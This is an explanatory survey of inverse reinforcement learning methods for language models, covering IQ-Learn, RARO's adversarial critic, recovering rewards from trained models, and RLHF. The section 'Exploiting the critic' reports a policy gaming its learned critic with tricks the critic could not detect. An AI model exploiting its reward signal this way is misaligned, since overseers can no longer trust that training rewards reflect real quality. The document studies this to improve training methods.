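*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) adapts the offline form of IQ-Learn to language models. The method is behavioural cloning plus a penalty on the size of the implied reward, so without the penalty it is ordinary fine-tuning. On T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, it produced small gains in maths and summarisation and larger gains in output diversity. GAIL worked on T5 only when it started from a fine-tuned model, and it was very hard to stabilise on the newer PaLM 2.

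Sampling accounts for much of the training time. On the largest T5 model, an ordinary fine-tuning update took 1.03 seconds and an IQ-Learn update took 1.36 seconds. Generating a batch of the model's own answers took another 1.82 seconds, so an IQ-Learn update with fresh samples takes about three times as long as a fine-tuning update. In a test on school maths problems, these samples made the answers more diverse but hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to the learner's inability to undo a mistake.

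The model's own samples mattered more for the reward, and Wulfmeier and colleagues found that they were important for getting consistent correlations on all the tasks. When the model generated a tenth of the training examples, the rank correlation between learned rewards and a standard quality measure was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for maths. The maths figure may be low because the measure depends only on the final number, while the implied reward is summed over every token.

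### Why learn a reward before a policy?

A reward model fitted to a dataset can't contain more information about the expert than the dataset does, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training a policy on a learned reward still tends to beat fitting the policy directly.

They first prove that it shouldn't, under idealised assumptions. If every reward in the class is the log-probability of some policy in the policy class, and both steps reach their exact optimum, then fitting a reward and optimising it gives the same policy as direct likelihood training. The corresponding result for demonstrations is easy to check. Suppose the reward is $\log\pi$ itself, and an update raises it on demonstrations and lowers it on the model's own samples. On average, the second part contributes

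$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid q)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid q) = \nabla\sum_y \pi(y \mid q) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

If the reward is just the policy in another form, only the fine-tuning gradient remains, so contrasting demonstrations with the model's own answers cannot help.

Their experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, with people's choices between pairs of summaries as data. They trained one policy directly on these pairs. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, used it to rank 25 new summaries per prompt, and trained the policy on the best and worst of them. Both policies used the same starting model and optimiser, but the one with the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whatever the amount of data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new summaries barely changed the result, so extra training examples don't explain the difference.

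Swamy and colleagues propose that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a few routes show that reaching the goal is good and walking through walls is bad, while a policy must specify the right direction in every cell. Learning a simple reward first restricts the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. If so, learning a reward first should give no advantage when judging is as hard as writing. In their tests, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point with two-word summaries. It vanished when the reward counted words shared with a particular reference summary, because a judge would then have to memorise the reference for every prompt.

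These tests support the explanation for one task and one family of fairly small models, and they used preferences instead of demonstrations. The accompanying theorem also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the optimal policy for the simple reward. A poor solver may return a policy that isn't optimal for any simple reward, and the argument then gives no reason to expect that policy to beat direct fitting.

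### Training a critic alongside the policy

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train a model to reason from questions and expert answers, without the expert's reasoning. Their method, RARO, uses one language model as both the policy and a critic that provides the reward. Each round works as follows:

1. The model reasons about each question and answers it, 16 times per question.
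2. Acting as the critic, it compares one of these answers with the expert's answer to the same question. It reasons again, then picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for a correct choice and, on the maths tasks, 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.
4. A reinforcement learning step updates the model in both roles. Half of the critic's training pairs contain answers from earlier rounds.

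When the two answers are equally good, the reward for ties gives the critic a better option than guessing, which would earn it 0.5 on average. The critic should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55 percent sure.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), on a collection of harder maths problems called DeepMath, and on poetry. The table gives accuracy for the maths tasks and, for poetry, the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one. The models had 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for the other tasks.

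| Training method | Countdown | DeepMath | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

Pretraining makes this search possible. A random policy opens a lock with 20 binary choices about once in a million attempts, while the pretrained model solves 2 percent of Countdown puzzles even before reinforcement learning. If it had a 2 percent chance on every puzzle, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed 28 percent of the time. But 2 percent is an average over easy and hard puzzles, and on a puzzle where the model's chance is one in 10,000, all 16 attempts fail 99.8 percent of the time.

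RARO also restores a way to recover from mistakes. In one example, the model has to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6, and it writes 19 failed attempts before finding 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). It can't erase the failures, but the critic receives only the final answer.

The last row of the table is a control that runs the same reinforcement learning algorithm on the true reward. On DeepMath, this solver gets 8.7 points more from the true reward than from the critic, so the solver's limits alone can't explain RARO's result. On Countdown, the control also exposed a solver failure. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to 53.5 percent with the true reward and 49.7 percent with RARO, and in both cases it declined as training went on. Without this control, the decline could easily have looked like a fault in the critic.

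### Exploiting the critic

When Cai and colleagues trained the critic only on current answers, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect. After about 300 steps the critic's reward swung sharply, and eventually the critic output a tie every time, giving the policy nothing to learn from. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, accuracy was 35.4 percent without old answers in the critic's training data and 41.3 percent with them. A critic that didn't reason before judging also ended up outputting only ties.

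Even with the full method, both roles' rewards oscillated on poetry. Cai and colleagues also note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training. The final critic is therefore doubtful as a reusable reward, and they didn't test it by training a new policy on it from scratch.

Later methods differ in what the critic scores and whether it is the only source of reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) limits the critic to named properties of a response, so that people can inspect the reward, and refits it as the policy changes. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a critic trained on human demonstrations with an automatic correctness check, which the policy can't pass just by sounding like the expert. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) keeps the critic as the only source of reward.

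### Is the policy optimal for its critic?

The reward gradient requires answers from the optimal policy for the current reward. Cai and colleagues use answers from the current policy instead. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns rewards for the steps of a solution, also approximates $Z$ with samples from the current policy. It describes learning the reward fully before training a policy as intractable for language models.

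This substitution can make a large difference to the policy. For Countdown, RARO sets $\beta = 0.001$ and gives the policy's reward a weight of 1/2. By the formula for $\pi_r$, raising an answer's reward by only 0.01 relative to another's multiplies their probability ratio by $e^{5} \approx 148$. A single policy step changes that ratio far less. The derivation also covers only a critic that judges one answer at a time. With that critic, the small model reached 36.9 percent on DeepMath, compared with 41.3 percent with the pairwise critic that RARO uses.

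One of their experiments indirectly measures how much more reward the policy could have earned. They had the trained 7-billion-parameter model answer each DeepMath question 16 times and let the critic choose a winner in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 percent, so the policy could already produce answers that the critic rightly ranked higher, but it didn't produce them reliably. This is evidence of solver error, although the critic compared two of the model's answers in each match, whereas in training it compared each answer with an expert's.

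More training between reward updates would reduce this error but require more compute. RARO's steps already take 15 to 32 percent longer than steps with an automatic check, and RARO needs more steps. The 7-billion-parameter runs used 32 H100 GPUs.

### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

IRL can also treat a finished language model as the expert and ask what reward its developers trained it on. If the training used a KL penalty and reached the optimum, rearranging the formula for $\pi_r$ gives the answer directly:

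$$r(q,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)} + c(q).$$

Suppose training made a polite reply four times as likely and an insult half as likely. The polite reply's reward is then higher by $\beta\log 8 \approx 2.1\beta$. Only a constant for each prompt remains unknown. But if the original training stopped early, the expert's behaviour now contains the solver error, so this calculation gives the reward for which the finished model is optimal, which may differ from the one its developers used.

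In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) use only the models' outputs. They trained small models, with up to 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. For each model family, they collected 20,000 pairs of outputs, one from before this training and one from after, and fitted a reward to score the later output higher. Their method puts extra weight on "failures", which are pairs that the reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Retraining the original model on the recovered reward left 6 percent of outputs toxic, compared with 9 percent for standard IRL and 4 percent for the true reward.

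It is less clear that they recovered the true reward. On one model, the variant that finds failures without toxicity labels classified outputs best, with an F1 score of 0.80 compared with 0.76 for standard IRL. But the reward it learned was further from the true reward, with a STARC distance of 0.82 compared with 0.71 for standard IRL. The paper's text credits this variant with the lowest distance, but its results table contradicts that. With toxicity labels, the distance fell to 0.63.

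Patel and colleagues prove that stricter constraints on failures shrink the set of possible rewards, which helps only if the true reward stays in the set. A detoxified model sometimes gives the more toxic of two outputs by chance, and the method then puts extra weight on a mislabeled pair.

### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits its reward to people's choices between outputs instead of to demonstrations. In a single round, developers fit the reward once and then train the policy on it, so a weak solver can't distort the reward. A strong solver can still cause problems because its outputs may move beyond the reward model's training data, as *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* points out.

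Developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and refit the reward. This corrects the reward for the outputs the policy now produces, but it also reintroduces the weakness of the IRL loop, because people judge only those outputs and a good answer that the policy never produces gets no comparison. Errors can also build up. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study of repeated RLHF rounds by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi as evidence that training can amplify a misspecified reward.

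Experiments with related methods show that another round of training can help or hurt. In the Reddit experiments, Swamy and colleagues took a policy already trained directly on the preferences and improved it with one more round, using a reward model fitted to the same data. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. In each round, they treated the expert's answer as better than a new answer from the model. Accuracy on Countdown fell from 40.4 percent after one round to 32.5 after two and 32.2 after three. On poetry, the 3-billion-parameter model scored best after the third round. Neither group collected new human judgements between rounds.

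### Which guarantees carry over?

The formula for the maximum-entropy gradient carries over exactly, and so does the bias that a poor policy causes in it.

The additive bound, which limits the imitation gap to $\varepsilon + \delta$, holds in any Markov decision process, so it also covers text. The policy's average shortfall from the expert, $\varepsilon$, can still be measured, but the reward player's regret, $\delta$, is harder to bound. The proof that small steps keep $\delta$ low assumes linear rewards with bounded weights, and a critic that is itself a language model has neither. Cai and colleagues leave bounds on the number of samples to future work. The additive bound also applies to a mixture of all the policies, whereas Cai and colleagues keep the single version that scores best in validation. On the maths tasks, that validation apparently used the automatic check that RARO does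 not use in training.

Expert resets, which start practice from states in the demonstrations, need no special simulator with a language model, because any piece of text can serve as a starting point. The polynomial guarantee for them is still of little use, because the bound grows with the square of the number of actions. Sun and van der Schaar put the number of actions at around a million for language models, which makes the bound about 250 billion times larger than with two actions. Resets into the middle of a solution also require demonstrations that show the expert's reasoning. DeepMath includes worked solutions, but Cai and colleagues discarded them so that every method would train on the same answers.
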